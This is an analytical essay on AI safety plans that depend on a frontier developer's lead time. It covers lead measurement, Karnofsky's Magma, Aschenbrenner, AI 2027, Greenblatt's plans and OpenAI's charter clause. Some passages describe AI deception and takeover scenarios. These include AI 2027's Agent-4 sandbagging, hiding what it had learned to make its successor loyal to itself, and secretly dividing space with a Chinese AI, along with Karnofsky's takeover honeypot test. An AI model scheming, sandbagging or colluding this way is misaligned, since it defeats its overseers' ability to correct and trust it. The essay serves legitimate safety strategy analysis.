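# AI safety plans that depend on the leading developer having time to spare

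## What a lead in AI is and what it means to spend it

A handful of companies train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. The best known of these *frontier developers* are the American companies OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Chinese companies such as Moonshot and Zhipu are some months behind. Many researchers, and the heads of several of the companies, think future models could do catastrophic damage, either because people misuse them or because the models act against their developers' intentions. Preventing that takes time, because developers have to test a model, find out why it misbehaves and train it again. If a company pauses to do this, a less careful rival may overtake it.

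Several AI safety plans assume that some developer or country will be far enough ahead to slow down and still come first. The plans differ considerably, but they all depend on a lead, a word people use to mean several different things.

Here a *lead* is how far one developer or country is ahead of the next, usually given as the number of months the follower needs to reach the leader's present capability. *Spending* a lead means using that time for safety work or delay instead of further capability gains. The *margin* is the part of the lead that the leader can spend before the nearest rival catches up. If a rival speeds up or steals the leader's work, the margin can be smaller than the apparent lead, so a leader who seems six months ahead may have only two or three months to spend.

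### Months, scores and chips

A lead is most often stated in months. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many standard tests into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 on it, and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. The gap in months is the time from when a leading model first beat the score of the follower's best model to when the follower released that model. The commenter StanislavKrym, replying to Abu Baker (2026) in *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, worked this out for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scores 162. GPT-5.5 Pro had first exceeded that score on 23 April 2026, and Moonshot released its model on 23 October, a gap of six months. Epoch AI's average gap for Chinese models since 2023 is seven months.

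A lead given in months measures how long ago the leader had the capabilities the follower has now. A plan to wait depends instead on how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current capabilities. The two are equal only if the follower progresses as fast as the leader did. If the leader took six months, a follower half as fast will need twelve.

Another way to measure a lead is by the difference in test scores. Business Today (2026), citing Stanford University's AI Index, reported that Anthropic's top model led its Chinese rivals by just 2.7% in March 2026, and quoted the index's conclusion that the gap had "effectively closed". Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 9% in May and 6% in June, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026). Its average for the previous twelve months was 10% to 15%. Those months include March, so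 the AI Index and Bloomberg figures almost certainly measure different things.

Safety plans that use a lead need it measured in time, and converting benchmark scores into months is harder than it looks. Epoch AI estimates that the best score on its index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a gap of 8 points equals about seven months. Yet when Epoch AI compared the best open-weight models (those that anyone can download) with the best closed ones in 2026, it found an average gap of 8 points and an average lag of only four months. Perhaps the frontier has recently moved faster than its trend. A single strong release would also explain the difference, because it would open a wide gap in points overnight.

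The remaining measure is the ratio of the two sides' computing power, or *compute*, meaning how many advanced chips each has to train and run models. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* gives the United States ten times as much compute as China and converts this into a lead of one to two years, or half to one model generation (GPT-4 to GPT-5 is one generation). Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, an analysis for the research group Forethought, uses a ratio of nine to one. He contrasts a "multiyear lead on compute" with a lead in research and development of only a few months. A compute ratio describes how fast each side could advance but gives little indication of how far each has already advanced. Research speed also rises much less than proportionally with compute. Parrack estimates that a company with about 3.5 times its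 rival's compute does research perhaps 1.9 times as fast, which is close to the square root of the compute ratio.

Two cars driving to the same town show how these measures can disagree. If the first car is ten minutes ahead, it is 15 kilometres in front when both are driving at 90 kilometres an hour on the open road. In traffic at 6 kilometres an hour, it is still ten minutes ahead but only one kilometre in front. It may also have an engine nine times as powerful, which helps a lot on the open road but not at all in traffic. Test scores can bunch up as the cars do in traffic, since most tests have a maximum mark and good models score close together just below it. Two newspapers can therefore both be right when one reports that China has nearly closed the gap and the other reports a lag of seven months.

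All three measures also reduce many abilities to one number. Bauschard (2026) asks in *The Race to What?*, "Lead on which capabilities, by how much, and for how long?" According to the ChinaTechNews.com report, for example, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 reached the top of a world ranking for agentic coding, in which a model carries out many-step programming tasks by itself, while Chinese models as a group were still behind.

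### Whose lead, and in which models

A company's lead over other companies differs from its country's lead over another country. Suppose that Anthropic is two months ahead of OpenAI and six months ahead of the best Chinese developer. Acting alone, Anthropic can wait two months before OpenAI passes it. Anthropic would then have lost its lead, but the United States would still be ahead of China. To spend the other four months, OpenAI, Google and any other American company in between would have to slow down too. Abu Baker argues along roughly these lines that slowing down for a month or so would not give China the lead, so the early phase of a slowdown needs an understanding between a few American companies but no treaty.

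The compute figures also depend on whether countries or companies are being compared. Parrack's nine-to-one ratio is between the United States and China, while his 3.5-to-one ratio is between a leading American company and a Chinese counterpart. America's chips are spread across several competing firms, and Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its compute when the United States cannot.

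Policy writers mostly have the national lead in mind. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that the United States and its allies must stay ahead of authoritarian governments. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* recommends lengthening the American lead over China "to buy more time to manage risks", which is spending a lead in the sense used here. Neither argument shows that any one company has time to spare.

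A lead in released models is also different from a lead in unreleased ones. Public rankings cover models the public can use, but the leading companies have stronger ones they haven't released, so a company ranked second can have the strongest model overall. Parrack mentions one that OpenAI was about to release in September 2026 before cancelling over safety concerns.

Whether a company has spent its lead depends on whether the lead is commercial or in capability. A company that holds back a finished model gives up customers and revenue, but it keeps its lead in capability if its researchers go on using that model to build the next one. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes that the company has at many points given up "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for the sake of its mission. That claim is about market position, and a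 company can lose some of that position without slowing its research.

### When a leader can afford to wait

Call the lead L and the extra time that safety work needs T, both in months. T covers only the delay, so testing that fits alongside ordinary development adds nothing to it. A leader can take the time and stay ahead only if

T < L.

Suppose a method for controlling a new system takes six months to design, build and test once the rest of the system works, a figure the philosopher Nick Bostrom has used as an illustration. A developer with a nine-month lead would finish the work still three months ahead of its rival, while one with a four-month lead would have two months of work left when its rival caught up.

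Instead of stopping, the leader can slow down. *Pacing* means deliberately advancing capabilities more slowly than the developer could. A leader that works at half speed for a year falls six months behind its own schedule, so a rival moving at the leader's former full speed closes a six-month gap in that year. Pacing therefore uses up a lead over a longer period but does not enlarge it. The leader does better only if the rival was already slower, because the leader can then slow to the rival's speed and maintain the gap indefinitely. Parrack's case for pacing relies on this difference in speed. He argues that the United States has so much more compute that it could match China's speed of research with a fraction of its chips and use the rest for safety and security.

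Whether the condition holds can depend on how the lead is measured. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, thinks that "an extra year or two" of work on alignment, which means making models do what their developers intend, could greatly reduce the risk. A T of twelve months is too long for a seven-month lead, but it might just fit within the one to two years that Astral Codex Ten derives from compute. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reports with approval that Amodei believes the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. Amodei's plan nonetheless includes trying to coordinate with authoritarian governments, which would lengthen the time available if it succeeded.

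The inequality depends on three assumptions: the leader knows L, L stays fixed while the leader waits, and the leader chooses to wait.

The lead, L, is hard to know, and the leader is not much better placed to estimate it than anyone else, because it can see its own unreleased models but has to guess at its rivals'. *As the world debates the risks of AI* (Chan and Castillo, 2026) quotes Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University, who calls the gap between American and Chinese models "narrow and fragile". A careful leader would probably plan on the low end of its estimate, which may be close to nothing when the gap is narrow.

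L is also unlikely to stay fixed, and could grow or shrink. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that the right question about China is how large the gap would be if American companies slowed down. They divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part, from domestic chips, talent and data, and a part that comes from the United States through channels such as smuggled chips, espionage and distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. If the American part is large, slowing the leader also slows the follower, and L grows. An essay in Lawfare makes the related point that knowledge about AI leaks so readily that racing ahead often speeds up the competition. But Parrack warns that a rival who steals the leader's models or methods could erase much or all of a lead overnight, and that a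 leader who had paused would have nothing newer to fall back on.

The leader must also choose to spend its lead on safety. It could use the same time to win more customers or extend its lead, and game theorists have modeled when a competitor would choose these over safety. Leopold Aschenbrenner writes in his essay series Situational Awareness (2024) that "Every month of lead will matter for safety too", which is true only if somebody uses the extra months for safety. Amodei admits that a company at the front has more influence over the others but also accelerates the whole field by being there.

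### Bostrom's frontrunner

Much of this thinking goes back to Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He asked whether the frontrunner might gain a "decisive strategic advantage", enough of an edge in technology and other resources to dominate the world completely. He thought this depended on how much time separated the frontrunner from the next project and how long the "takeoff" lasted, meaning the passage from roughly human-level AI to something far beyond it.

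To estimate the gap between the leading AI project and the next, Bostrom looked at races between the great powers in the twentieth century. The first American atomic bomb came about 49 months before the first Soviet one, and the first Soviet astronaut one month before the first American. He concluded that lags of a few months to a few years were typical. One project would therefore almost certainly finish a takeoff lasting days or weeks before another began, while several would go through a takeoff lasting decades at the same time.

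In his middle case, a project needs a year to get from the human level to strong superintelligence. It takes nine months to reach the point where the AI does most of the work of improving itself, and three more months to finish. The frontrunner starts six months before its rival and finishes in month 12, while the rival doesn't reach the nine-month point until month 15. The lead is six months throughout, but it amounts to a much larger gap in capability near the end because progress is much faster then.

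Bostrom discussed at length what a frontrunner could do with such power, including shutting down its rivals for good. He compared this to the American nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949. Some prominent intellectuals wanted the United States to threaten the Soviet Union with a first strike. In 1946 the government instead proposed the Baruch plan, under which it would have given up its monopoly and placed nuclear technology under an international agency. Stalin refused, and the American lead of about four years ended without an agreement.

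The book also warns that a race leads competitors to skimp on safety. In later work, Bostrom concluded that the leader in a tight race cannot pause without losing its place, possibly to someone less careful. A leader with some slack can spend its lead by pausing or by accepting a safe system that performs worse than an unsafe one.

Readers disputed how much a lead would matter if progress was gradual. In an online reading group discussion, *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014), the researcher Paul Christiano agreed that very fast changes could give one project a decisive advantage, but short of that he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional. Kokotajlo (2019) argued the opposite in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, but later added a note that his original argument had "made a big mistake". The plans that concern AI developers today can work with a smaller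 lead than Bostrom's frontrunner had, because the leader only needs T months to spare at the right moment and does not have to dominate anyone.

Bostrom has since proposed his own timing rule. Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development* summarises it as moving quickly until artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, then pausing for perhaps weeks to months before using it. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Bostrom expects safety research to advance fastest early in the pause, when researchers can finally study the real system.

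### Five plans

The most direct plan is to build as long a lead as possible and use it up on safety work when the most dangerous systems are close. OpenAI's 2018 charter promises nearly the opposite, that if a safety-conscious project comes close to AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start helping it. Anthropic's founders chose to stay among the leaders to influence how the others behave, through what Amodei calls a "race to the top". Several developers have promised to add safeguards, or to pause, when a model nears a set level of dangerous capability. The newest plan is for the leading companies to slow down together while the United States is still ahead of China. According to the think tank IFP, more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies asked the US government in July 2026 to build the capacity to pace AI development through international coordination.

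## Build a lead and use it up on safety work

Supporters of this plan assume that somebody will build dangerous AI whatever the careful developers do. A company that stays out because it fears a catastrophe doesn't prevent one, and it leaves the decisions to people who worry less. If the company gets ahead, it will be the only one with the dangerous systems for some months. Those could be the most productive months that safety research ever has, because researchers could study the real systems, as in Bostrom's proposed pause, and put thousands of copies of them to work on the problem. Afterwards the company could give its rivals any method that worked.

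Writers have worked out several detailed versions of the plan since 2022. The leader is a company in some versions and a country in others, and its assumed lead ranges from one month to almost two years.

### Karnofsky's Magma

In *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?*, Karnofsky (2022) imagines a leading AI developer called Magma. The plan starts when Magma has good reason to think that within a year it can build transformative AI, which roughly means AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Magma also has between six months and two years to take special measures before there is much chance of anyone else deploying such a system.

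Karnofsky measures Magma's lead as the time until a rival deploys its own system, which may be later than when the rival catches up. Magma still has some time if a rival has caught up but is cautiously testing its system, whereas a reckless rival ends the lead as soon as its system works.

Magma takes a risk whether it deploys its AI or waits. If it deploys, the AI may have picked up unintended goals and may take control once it can. Karnofsky adopts the researcher Ajeya Cotra's premise that training by human feedback on many kinds of task would, by default, produce AI that tries to overpower humanity. Penalising the bad behaviour that supervisors notice might only teach the AI to hide it. If Magma waits, a less careful company may deploy something just as dangerous. A lead gives Magma time to make deployment safer before the risk of waiting becomes serious.

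Most of Karnofsky's essay describes what Magma could do in that time. It could split hard tasks into pieces small enough for a supervisor to judge, so that training rewards the right behaviour. It could search for unusual inputs that make a system misbehave and train against them. It could also re-examine code that has already passed its checks, with a hundred times the normal effort. He particularly emphasizes having AI systems check one another, with different abilities and rewards to make it hard for them to collude.

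One of his proposals shows why this requires time to spare. Magma places a system in a virtual environment where it is supposed to help weaker AIs but could seize control. Whatever the system does, Magma commits to spending $10 million on running the environment and then shutting down both the environment and the system, with no penalty for a takeover. A system that wants power therefore has little reason to behave, since good behaviour gains it only the hope that some future AI will repay the favour. If it takes over, Magma gets a warning. A company with a rival a few weeks behind would probably skip a test like this, because it costs a lot and doesn't improve the product.

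Some of the work also takes time that more staff or chips cannot replace, which Karnofsky calls *serial time*. AI may find security holes quickly, but developing a secure operating system takes much longer than patching individual holes. Judging a dispute between two AI systems may be slow too. Some of this work can begin only once highly capable systems exist.

Once Magma has systems that are safe enough, it uses them to patch vulnerabilities across the economy, do alignment research that it can share with competitors, and help governments check that nobody is building something dangerous. Each success makes rivals' systems less of a threat for a while, which gives Magma time to build a stronger system safely, and this cycle could repeat many times. If the tests keep finding serious problems, Magma should use the evidence to argue for slowing AI development everywhere. *Nearcast-based deployment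 problem analysis*, Karnofsky's companion essay on when and how to deploy, uses the same window of six months to two years.

Karnofsky was unsure that any of this would be enough. He had little sympathy for anyone who put the chance of an AI takeover in this scenario below 10% or above 90%. He thought the outlook was very bad if the systems quickly became far more capable than their supervisors, because almost none of the measures would help. *The current alignment plan, and how we might improve it*, a talk that borrows heavily from his deployment essay, put the risk of takeover at 10% to 20%, which the speaker considered terrible.

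### Aschenbrenner's margin of error

In Situational Awareness, Leopold Aschenbrenner, who used to work at OpenAI, describes a lead held by countries, with the United States and its democratic allies ahead of China. He expects whoever leads on superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, to gain a decisive military advantage. He also expects the period around superintelligence's arrival to be volatile and dangerous, and thinks that only "a healthy lead" would give the democracies a "margin of error" to get through it.

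Aschenbrenner considers a lead healthy if it is closer to two years than to two months. He argues that the United States will most need to be careful during the "intelligence explosion", when AI systems do most of the research on their successors and progress becomes very fast. With a two-month lead, he says, fear of China would drive the country through this stage at full speed, with no margin for safety. With two years, it could give up part of the lead if alignment turned out to need more work. He sets no test result or date that would trigger the slowdown, so it would depend on the judgment of whoever was in charge. In his account, the plan ends with an American-led regime to stop the spread of superintelligence, as treaties have tried to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. He sees no other realistic route to such a regime.

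This version relies on the same months of lead both to keep the United States militarily ahead and to provide time for safety work, but a month spent on alignment no longer counts towards military superiority. A government that accepted Aschenbrenner's view of the military stakes might be very reluctant to spend any on safety work.

### A slowdown month by month

The fullest account of a leader using up its lead is a work of forecasting fiction. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows an invented American company, OpenBrain, through a race with two alternative endings, one in which OpenBrain keeps racing and humanity loses control, and another in which it slows down. OpenBrain starts out three to nine months ahead of its American competitors and about six months ahead of DeepCent, the leading Chinese company. Kokotajlo and colleagues based the six months on their judgment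 of real companies. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, a month after OpenAI released the comparable o1, but they thought OpenAI had probably had something as good as R1 a few months before it launched o1.

By August 2027, OpenBrain's lead has shrunk to two months, partly because Chinese spies stole one of its models in February. DeepCent's AI systems make its research ten times as fast as humans could manage alone. OpenBrain's systems reached that speedup in June, and by August they make its research 25 times as fast. OpenBrain has therefore done between 20 and 50 months' worth of ordinary research in two months. If OpenBrain stopped its research, DeepCent would need two to five months to catch up at its August speed.

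In September OpenBrain has a system called Agent-4 that is better at AI research than any human. Its safety researchers notice that Agent-4 does some alignment tasks better when they add random noise to it, as though it had been doing them badly on purpose. Instruments that read its internal activity also keep detecting thoughts about deception and takeover. The researchers want to stop using it and go back to the previous model. The company's leaders are interested, but the evidence is circumstantial, and a pause could give China the lead.

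In October a whistleblower leaks the researchers' memo to the *New York Times*, and a public outcry follows. The government puts its own officials on a committee to oversee the company, and the committee votes six to four to slow down. Karnofsky had instead imagined a company preparing in advance.

OpenBrain cuts the shared memory that half a million copies of Agent-4 use to coordinate. It brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers, which gives it five times as much expertise. The researchers isolate older copies of Agent-4, ask each the same questions and get contradictory answers. They discover that Agent-4 had largely worked out how to read the inner workings of AI systems and was hiding this so that it could make the next model loyal to itself. OpenBrain shuts it down and trains a replacement, Safer-1, which reasons in English that people can read. Safer-1 still has the wrong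 goals, but it can't plot much without somebody noticing. It is also much less capable, speeding up research 20 times, compared with 70 times for Agent-4.

In November the President acts to keep other American companies from overtaking OpenBrain while it slows down. He uses the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry for national defence, to shut down the AI projects of the five nearest competitors and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI compute rises from 20% to 50%.

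By December the lead over China is gone, and OpenBrain and DeepCent run systems of similar ability. But OpenBrain has five times as much compute, and AI now does the research on both sides, so China can no longer count on brilliant human researchers to make up the difference. Chinese leaders fear that America will build an insurmountable lead. They want both countries to slow down, and they consider going to war if that doesn't happen. The two governments discuss several kinds of agreement but settle on none.

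In January 2028 the safety work produces Safer-2, an aligned model with readable reasoning. Hundreds of researchers have tried many ways of training Safer-1, reading its reasoning each time to see which goals it had learned. DeepCent suspects that its own system has the same fault as Agent-4 but is afraid to slow down, so it adopts a quick alignment method, which fails.

The extra compute puts OpenBrain ahead again from February. Its research runs at 200 times human speed and DeepCent's at 150 times, while American cyberattacks slow Chinese progress by 40%. In April, OpenBrain reaches superintelligence with Safer-4. Some alignment researchers beg for more time because the AI systems themselves wrote most of the tests that Safer-4 passed. They don't get it because DeepCent is too close.

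In July the Chinese system secretly offers Safer-4 a deal. The two AIs agree on a treaty for their governments to sign, enforced by chips that can run only a jointly designed AI. They also privately agree to divide the resources of space between themselves. Humans on the American side remain in charge, although the story leaves open whether that means the public or a small committee.

The two-month lead was shorter than the slowdown, which took about three months, from the vote in October to an aligned model in January. By the rule that the safety work must take less time than the lead, OpenBrain should have failed. It survived DeepCent catching up because it had so much more compute, most of it taken from its American competitors. Before the merger it had only twice as much as DeepCent. The story also depends on researchers finding a training method that works within weeks, and *AI 2027*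 itself describes the ending's assumptions about alignment as optimistic.

Kokotajlo and his co-authors say repeatedly that the slowdown is a forecast of how humanity might muddle through with luck, not a plan they recommend. They also say that many people, "most notably Anthropic and OpenAI", seemed to be aiming for something like it, and they asked those people to write out their own version. Anthropic, at least, has since promised to delay development in some circumstances if it is clearly ahead.

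### Greenblatt's four plans

In 2025 the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt sorted plans for avoiding an AI takeover by how much lead time somebody is willing to spend. In Plan A, governments cooperate to slow AI development down. In Plan B, the US government is committed enough to take strong measures to gain time, possibly including sabotage of foreign projects. Plan C depends mainly on a leading company being willing to use its lead for safety work. In Plan D, the company's leaders are unwilling to do that, and its safety team does what it can while the company trains more powerful systems.

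Plan C is the closest to Magma. Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, set it out in a 2026 roadmap that they call a very rough draft. According to *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, a summary by another writer, they assume a responsible company whose competitors will overtake it within one to twelve months if it stops. Its leaders would make large sacrifices, such as slowing down for several months, but they still lean towards carrying on.

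The roadmap is more exact than the earlier versions about when to spend the lead. The company prepares until AI makes its research labour about three times as productive. It then keeps increasing capabilities, using safeguards to control the systems, until the systems reach a level the roadmap calls Min-H. AI at that level could take over managing AI development from humans if it were also trustworthy. The company stops there by default and spends most of its lead on making the systems trustworthy. It then carries out what Greenblatt and Larsen call the *handoff*, after which AI does virtually all the work of building its successors and makes the strategic decisions.

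Stopping so late is risky because the company has to control some very capable systems along the way. Greenblatt and Larsen accept some of that risk to make the pause more productive. More capable AI can do safety research faster, and as a research subject it more closely resembles the systems that matter.

They would stop earlier in some cases. A company with a large lead could pause before Min-H and still have time to pause again there, though they think such a lead is unlikely in Plan C. Another reason to stop early would be that the safeguards were going to fail before Min-H. And if China advanced mainly by taking American models and methods, American companies could match the speed at which China would progress on its own.

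The company must also keep some of its lead in reserve. After the handoff the trusted AI still has to build its successors carefully, and competitors may be close behind with systems that nobody has made safe. With R months in reserve, the earlier condition T < L becomes

T + R < L.

A company with a four-month lead that reserves one month has three months for safety work. A company with a one-month lead, the bottom of the assumed range, has hardly any time to divide between the reserve and safety work.

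The roadmap describes four ways in which the plan could end well. If alignment takes few extra resources, the company gives the method to its competitors and they use it. If it still takes many, they probably won't, and the trusted AI has to advance faster than they do. The company could also press for regulation that forces the others to use the method or keeps them from building advanced AI at all. Otherwise it could stop them by sabotage, which in the extreme case means the company taking over the world, an outcome many people would regard as a catastrophe in itself.

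Greenblatt and Larsen also discuss a company deliberately letting competitors overtake it, which they call "self immolation". The company would stop increasing capabilities, put everything into safety and offer the results to whoever reached the handoff. They doubt that chief executives would agree to this, but find it quite plausible that it would turn out to have been the morally right choice.

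They write that even if a company carries out Plan C properly, "arguably the most likely outcome of this plan is misaligned AI takeover". They recommend it only as the best use of very limited time. In practice, they expect companies to do worse. A company would probably push capabilities past the point where it should have stopped, and humans would lose track of events without deciding to hand over control.

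### Does seeking a lead speed up the race?

A company that pushes to the front speeds up the whole field, as Amodei admits, so trying to gain time for safety could make dangerous systems arrive sooner. If a company lengthens its lead from three months to six, but the extra competition brings those systems forward by a year, safety researchers gain three months at the end and lose twelve before it. They benefit only if a month near the end is worth more than four earlier ones.

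*AI 2027* illustrates the problem well. China's leader commits his country fully to AI in 2026 after his advisers warn that he can no longer ignore the race. China then obtains the model that American researchers built to get ahead, and a year later the prospect of a permanent American lead brings the two countries close to war. This is only a story, but it comes from people who wanted to show a slowdown succeeding.

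People who favour building a lead reply that the race will happen anyway. Aschenbrenner thinks that no great power will ignore a technology that could decide wars, and Karnofsky's Magma would risk leaving AI development to somebody worse if it held back. That is a good answer to the claim that careful developers could prevent the race by staying out, but another strong competitor presumably still speeds it up at least a little.

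By Greenblatt and Larsen's reasoning, if AI does most of the safety research by the time of the pause, one late month could easily be worth more than four early ones. The early months would still have had their own value, because governments also need time to prepare, and AI cannot do all of that for them.

A developer can also lengthen its lead without speeding up, by protecting its work from theft. In *AI 2027*, better security in early 2027 would have kept DeepCent further behind and given OpenBrain a lead of more than two months. The objection is much weaker against this approach.

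Karnofsky himself has argued that people focus too much on who builds powerful AI first and too little on relieving competitive pressure. *Discussing how to align transformative AI if it's developed*, a response to his essay, proposes that Magma help other careful developers align their systems, and that the leading companies agree to deploy whichever system is best aligned. Magma might then hold back a fairly well-aligned AI because a competitor had a better one. Magma would still need time for testing, but it would no longer have to be first.

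### Later revisions

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, has moved furthest from the idea of a single leader. In 2026 it published *AI 2040*, a scenario it does recommend, in which the American and Chinese governments act together to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes the proposal as an arms control deal that lets each country take the time it needs without worrying that the other will cut corners and race ahead.

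OpenBrain's slowdown worked because one project absorbed the chips of its competitors. Under the new plan, which Kokotajlo explains in the podcast interview *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, several companies in several countries would instead reach similar levels of capability, so no project could build an overwhelming lead. If the deal broke down, each side could destroy the computing power the other had added since signing.

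Greenblatt and Larsen wrote their Plan C roadmap as a supplement to this scenario. One of the scenario's writers pointed out in the online discussion of *AI 2040* that the roadmap assumes far less time than Plan A would provide. A company's own lead is now the group's fallback if governments fail to agree.

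## Stop competing and help a safer rival: the clause in OpenAI's charter

Karnofsky's Magma and the fictional OpenBrain both needed to be ahead. OpenAI's charter, published in April 2018, contains a plan for a developer that has fallen behind.

The clause is a few sentences long, under the heading "Long-term safety". OpenAI wrote that it was worried about the last stage of AGI development becoming "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. OpenAI and the project would agree on the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed in the next two years.

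This *stop-and-assist clause* fits OpenAI's stated mission that AGI should benefit all of humanity. The company said it would consider the mission fulfilled if its work helped others achieve that outcome. The charter also commits OpenAI to staying at the cutting edge of AI capabilities, so the company has to try to lead while being ready to stop competing.

### Why stepping aside could create time

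The best argument for the clause is that by joining forces, two developers can gain time that neither would have had alone. Suppose that company A is close to AGI, OpenAI is two months behind it and a third company is five months behind it. Company A needs four months for safety work, so OpenAI would overtake it before it finished. If OpenAI stops competing, company A's lead over its nearest rival rises to five months, and it can finish the work with a month to spare.

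Nobody has to speed up to create those three extra months, so the clause avoids the main objection to building a lead, which is that doing so speeds up the whole field.

OpenAI's assistance might also shorten the work. Suppose it lent A as much computing power as A already had, and A used all of it for safety research. If research speed rises with roughly the square root of compute, as Parrack's estimate implies, the research would go about 1.4 times as fast, so four months of work would take a little under three. The saving would probably be smaller, because extra chips can't speed up some safety work.

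The promise could help before anyone invokes it. A leading developer that expects OpenAI to drop out has less reason to rush. A developer that hopes for OpenAI's help has a reason to be visibly careful, but also a reason to exaggerate how close it is to building AGI.

The clause's effect on safety depends on what the rival does with the time it gains when OpenAI stops competing. The clause requires nothing more of the rival once it has qualified for help, so the rival could use OpenAI's chips and researchers to reach AGI sooner and do no extra safety work. OpenAI could make its help conditional on the rival slowing down, and this would probably be the most important term in any agreement.

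The number of close rivals matters just as much. If the third company is two and a half months behind A, OpenAI's exit gives A only two extra weeks. To get its four months, A would need a similar promise from every company less than four months behind it, including any Chinese developer in that range. The clause works best in a race between two companies that are well ahead of everyone else.

### Judging whether a rival is safe and close

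OpenAI did not define "value-aligned" or say who would judge whether a project qualified. By default OpenAI would judge its own competitor, and it would have strong commercial reasons to say no. The term also describes the people running a project rather than their AI, and developers with excellent intentions can still train a system with the wrong goals.

OpenAI's founders had doubts about Google from the start. Before the company existed, Sam Altman, now its chief executive, wrote that if somebody was going to build AI anyway, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". *An Open Letter* quotes the message. The letter comes from Not For Private Gain, a campaign over OpenAI's legal structure whose organisers include a former OpenAI employee and several lawyers.

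Anthropic is a more likely candidate, since former OpenAI researchers founded it and it presents itself as a safety-focused company. But the two companies have disagreed about values too. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to give the US government unrestricted access to its AI for military use, and OpenAI signed its own deal with the Department of War that month. *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing* (Desmarais, 2026) describes both decisions. A director who supported OpenAI's deal might not consider Anthropic value-aligned, while one who agreed with Anthropic's refusal might wonder whether OpenAI itself was.

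It would also be hard for OpenAI to judge how close a rival is to AGI, because the best evidence is in the rival's unreleased models and internal research. The rival would have to give access to OpenAI, or to an outside panel that both companies trusted, before either had agreed to anything.

OpenAI's contract with Microsoft shows how awkward such a judgment can be. For years, Microsoft was due to lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. In October 2025 the companies agreed that Microsoft would keep rights to later models and that their revenue-sharing agreement would last until an independent panel verified that OpenAI had built AGI, according to *OpenAI completed restructuring, freeing it to go public*. Six months later, Willison (2026) noted in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* that the AGI term appeared to have ended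 altogether. The stop-and-assist clause requires a harder judgment, because OpenAI must forecast whether another developer will build AGI, while the contract only required the two companies to agree on whether OpenAI already had.

A two-year forecast could trigger the promise long before a lead of a few months became decisive, which would leave time to negotiate. But a project with a 55% chance of success within two years has a 45% chance of not succeeding by then. OpenAI might stop competing to help a project that then stalled, while a less careful competitor kept going.

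In November 2025, Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to publish any information about how it would put the clause into practice. The group's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) treats publication as one of several tests of whether OpenAI is open with the public.

### What stopping and assisting would involve

"Stop competing" could mean that OpenAI stops training more capable models, which would take it out of the race in capability, but keeps selling the ones it has. It could also mean that OpenAI withdraws its products. Continued sales would help pay for its researchers and chips, both of which A might want.

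The forms of assistance vary even more in their effects. Sharing safety research would be the easiest, and OpenAI has little reason to wait for AGI before doing it. Lending chips or staff would be a larger sacrifice. Handing over OpenAI's best models and training methods might help A's safety researchers, but it could also advance A's capabilities more than any other form of assistance.

How much OpenAI gave up would depend on how it carried out the clause. Greenblatt and Larsen's "self immolation", in which a company stops increasing capabilities and offers its safety results to whoever builds advanced AI first, resembles a mild version. A full merger would be the strongest version.

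In November 2023, within a day or two of removing Altman as chief executive, OpenAI's board discussed a proposal to merge with Anthropic, with Anthropic taking over the leadership. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder then on the board, described the discussion under oath in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. According to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, he did not know whether Anthropic had approached board member Helen Toner or she had approached Anthropic.

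The directors held a call with Anthropic's leaders, including Dario and Daniela Amodei, who were excited by the idea but raised practical obstacles. Sutskever said he was very unhappy about the proposal and the other directors were much more supportive. The talks were extremely brief. He believed the obstacles had ended them, but he did not know what those obstacles were.

The board was looking for new leaders in a crisis, and Sutskever's account of the proposal includes no judgment that Anthropic was close to AGI, so this was not a use of the clause. The episode does show that most of the people then in charge of OpenAI were willing to at least consider putting a rival's leaders in control. It also suggests that willingness would not be enough, because the other company has to want the merger and be able to carry it out.

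### Investors and directors

A company that stops competing gives up much of what its investors paid for. OpenAI's investors once accepted this possibility in writing. Before the company restructured in 2025, the operating agreement of its commercial arm put the mission and the charter's principles ahead of any obligation to make a profit, as Not For Private Gain pointed out in a letter about the restructuring plans.

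OpenAI now runs its business through a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Its directors must consider only the mission when they decide on safety and security issues, but they can weigh shareholders' interests in other decisions. They could therefore weigh those interests in deciding whether to stop competing, unless that counted as a safety issue. There is a good case that it does, because the charter puts the clause under "Long-term safety" and justifies it by the need for precautions, but a director who opposed the move could call it a sale of the business.

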